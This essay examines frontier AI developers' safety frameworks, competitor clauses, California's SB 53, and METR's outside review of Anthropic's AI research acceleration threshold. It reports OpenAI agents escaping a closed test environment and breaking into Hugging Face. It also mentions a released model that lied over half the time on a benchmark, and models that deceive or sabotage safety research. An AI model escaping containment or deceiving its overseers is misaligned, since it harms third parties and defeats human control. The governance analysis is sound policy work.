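Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has instead started from a lower level of safeguards and promised to raise it in certain circumstances. Its strongest promises concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic told investors it had met that threshold because of what it expects from future models.

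If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise would apply if even one careless rival were close behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have to keep either promise.

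Anthropic also judges the evidence about its rivals, and admits it will often have too little. Normally its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's old footnote. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but as SaferAI notes, OpenAI's leaders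 can make decisions without it, and the board can reverse those decisions.

In 2023 Campos thought that a clause of this kind nullified the commitments. That goes too far in OpenAI's case, because the company would have to announce and justify the change. But keeping stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none would not be difficult.

Defenders can reply that these clauses only state openly what a company would do anyway, and they are probably right about what it would do. But the clauses still weaken Karnofsky's forcing function, which depends on embarrassment. Falling short of a standard is much less embarrassing for a company that can point to an exception it published years earlier.

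### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's dispute was about what counts as a release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until April. Google said the March version was experimental. But people were already using it, and a developer that can choose the label can also choose when its reporting duties begin. Google's framework leaves it similar freedom. For example, safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anterola and colleagues were still using Google's September 2025 text when they compared thresholds in July 2026. In that text, Google says its approach will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

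Meta's "uniquely enable" condition matters because the company has published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, Meta could conclude that its own model enables nothing new, even though nobody can recall weights once they are public. Meta also commits to stress-testing safeguards only for models it isn't considering for external release. However, Meta's framework describes the outcomes it wants to prevent more concretely than most others, and the company says it will update the framework as it observes how people use its models.

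xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to SaferAI. xAI also released the model without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results, and published one in August. The final framework isn't empty. It sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI considers this the best example of its kind in the industry. In its 2026 framework xAI still reserves the right to change its approach.

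## The case that only outside checks and law can make thresholds bind

The leading developers write their own thresholds, test their own models against them and decide what the results mean. Supporters of outside checks think no company, however sincere its staff, can be trusted to do all three when billions of dollars depend on the outcome. They want independent experts to examine the evidence and governments to penalise companies that break their commitments.

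Some insiders took this view early. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that their own governance structures are not enough to change this. The signatories said employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept many of them quiet. They asked for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection from retaliation if they went public after those routes had failed.

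### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on three kinds of test: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on known weak points in web applications, and longer operations against a simulated network. OpenAI didn't treat these results as proof that the model had reached High, partly because the simulated network lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. But the company could no longer rule it out, so it applied "the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

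The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to deal with a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

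Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading, but its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It applied the cyber safeguards because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to omit the safeguards.

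This dispute has legal stakes. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and has forbidden misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the release appears to have followed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

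### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious question of interpretation arose in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High, but critics asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which the company had promised to halt further development.

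A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had qualified, since they had worked independently for days and combined several unknown flaws. But Johnston also saw room for dispute, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in this attack were severe enough.

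OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan put the question to the company for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving external advisers and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

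One break-in doesn't establish that a model can defeat many well-defended systems, so OpenAI might have had a reasonable case for High, which it could have made in public. Even a finding of Critical might not have halted development for long, because OpenAI promises to halt only until it has "specified" adequate standards for safeguards and security. Read literally, that would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the standards down, even if it had not yet met them.

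The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI had given in February. Johnston argued that models that could operate on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify, which no journalist or watchdog can do. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and a judgment will likely take much longer.

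### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic let outsiders see far more. Its threshold for AI research covers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer oversee it properly. Before version 3.0 of its policy, a model reached the first threshold in this area if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 replaced that test with whether AI was automating or dramatically speeding up research as a whole. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold.

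Zinner describes two ways to meet the current version. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The other depends on the pace of progress:

acceleration = progress per year now ÷ progress per year at baseline

The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, or two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed also counts.

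This is a much harder test than doubling the productivity of individual researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

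In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

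The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known from it how close the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

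On the same day, METR published a broader investigation, based on 11 weeks of examining benchmark scores of unreleased models, training and staffing data, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

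Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. A threshold of exactly 2 is therefore much more precise than the measurements available to test it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting as a reader of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising and backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

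METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public can't see it. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since a safety review that taught rivals how to accelerate would defeat its own purpose. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how many of them safety required. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

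METR had more independence here than in some earlier work. Anthropic could redact the November documents, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto a lighter review of the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic didn't use that right or redact anything.

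Outside review had also caught mistakes before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

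### The share-offering filing

Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, when it revised a paragraph in its share offering filing for the second time. In the original filing of October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It based the November 10 declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models. A day before the declaration, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

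A threshold that a company can meet by expectation lets it act before benchmarks confirm a doubling. Waiting for confirmation could mean acting too late, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Here the rule favoured caution, much as Anthropic's rule had for Opus 4. But outsiders can't examine an undisclosed forecast the way they can examine past benchmark scores. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

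Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company may have chosen the filing because securities law punishes misleading statements to investors. If so, a law unrelated to AI safety made Anthropic disclose its position sooner or more clearly than its own policy did. METR's review, five days earlier, may also have made it harder for Anthropic to say nothing, though the company gave neither reason.

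Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. Its promise to delay depends on how close its rivals are, and was unlikely to apply. Under its policy, the company instead plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and systematic alignment assessments that combine adversarial testing with the study of models' inner workings. Its Risk Reports are to describe progress on these plans and undergo external review.

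Anthropic presents more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. This answer was rather unprepared, since the company had said eight days earlier that it might imminently meet the threshold.

On November 18, the day before the share offering, the Center for AI Safety and other critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which objected to Anthropic's larger strategy. The signatories said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN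 #86*, 2026). The offering still raised more than $81 billion.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The company later did slow it to a limited extent with its November 30 measures.

### What law adds

SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which is part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

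Such a law could encourage companies to make vague promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation only because OpenAI had promised specific safeguards at a specific level. A company that promises to do whatever it considers appropriate is almost impossible to catch in a violation. Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this concern. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in the RSP, which is voluntary, and removed the pause commitment from it two months later.

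Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, and there is a more charitable explanation. Lawyers at any company would hesitate to turn an experimental policy into a legal obligation when its own staff expect to revise it several times a year. The separation also doesn't exempt the RSP from the law entirely, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But this explanation supports the same prediction, that companies will make fewer detailed promises in legally binding documents if those promises create legal risk.

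Gallagher considers the $1 million fine trivial for OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. But a fine too small to make a company keep a promise is probably also too small to explain why it would avoid making one. Lawsuits, investors and bad publicity seem more likely to worry executives. Raising the fine without specifying what a framework must contain would give companies more reason to be vague.

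The European Union addresses this problem more directly. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider the level they accept to be acceptable, and go ahead only if the risk stays within it. A framework as loose as some of those SaferAI examined therefore wouldn't satisfy the Code, although signatories still propose the risk levels themselves.

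Even when a threshold is a precise number, someone has to decide when it applies. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. About a week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding. Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and at first said the evaluations of the older model still applied. It later told the Midas Project it had done additional safety tests.

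Gallagher would prefer to separate the people who write the standards from the companies that must meet them. In American financial reporting, an independent board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and auditors check companies against them. An auditor alone would achieve little, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own compliance framework. The policy analyst Dean Ball, however, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. This argument has some force because Anthropic's acceleration is hard to measure. If a statute had fixed the limit at 2, regulators would still have had to argue over the same redacted charts.

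Federal law could weaken the state rules before anyone has tested them properly. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for frameworks or independent verification. Congress is also considering the Frontier Act, and a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some respects and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than no bill because it would override so much state law.

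### International red lines

National laws do not remove the main justification for a competitor clause, which is that a rival abroad may not follow the same rules. This is one reason some scientists want states to agree on red lines that no developer may cross. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed such limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. That deadline now looks unachievable. The closest precedent is a narrow one from November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents affirmed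 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement on self-improving AI would be much harder to verify, as METR's experience with a cooperative company suggests.

The public has little trust in either voluntary commitments or government regulation. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.
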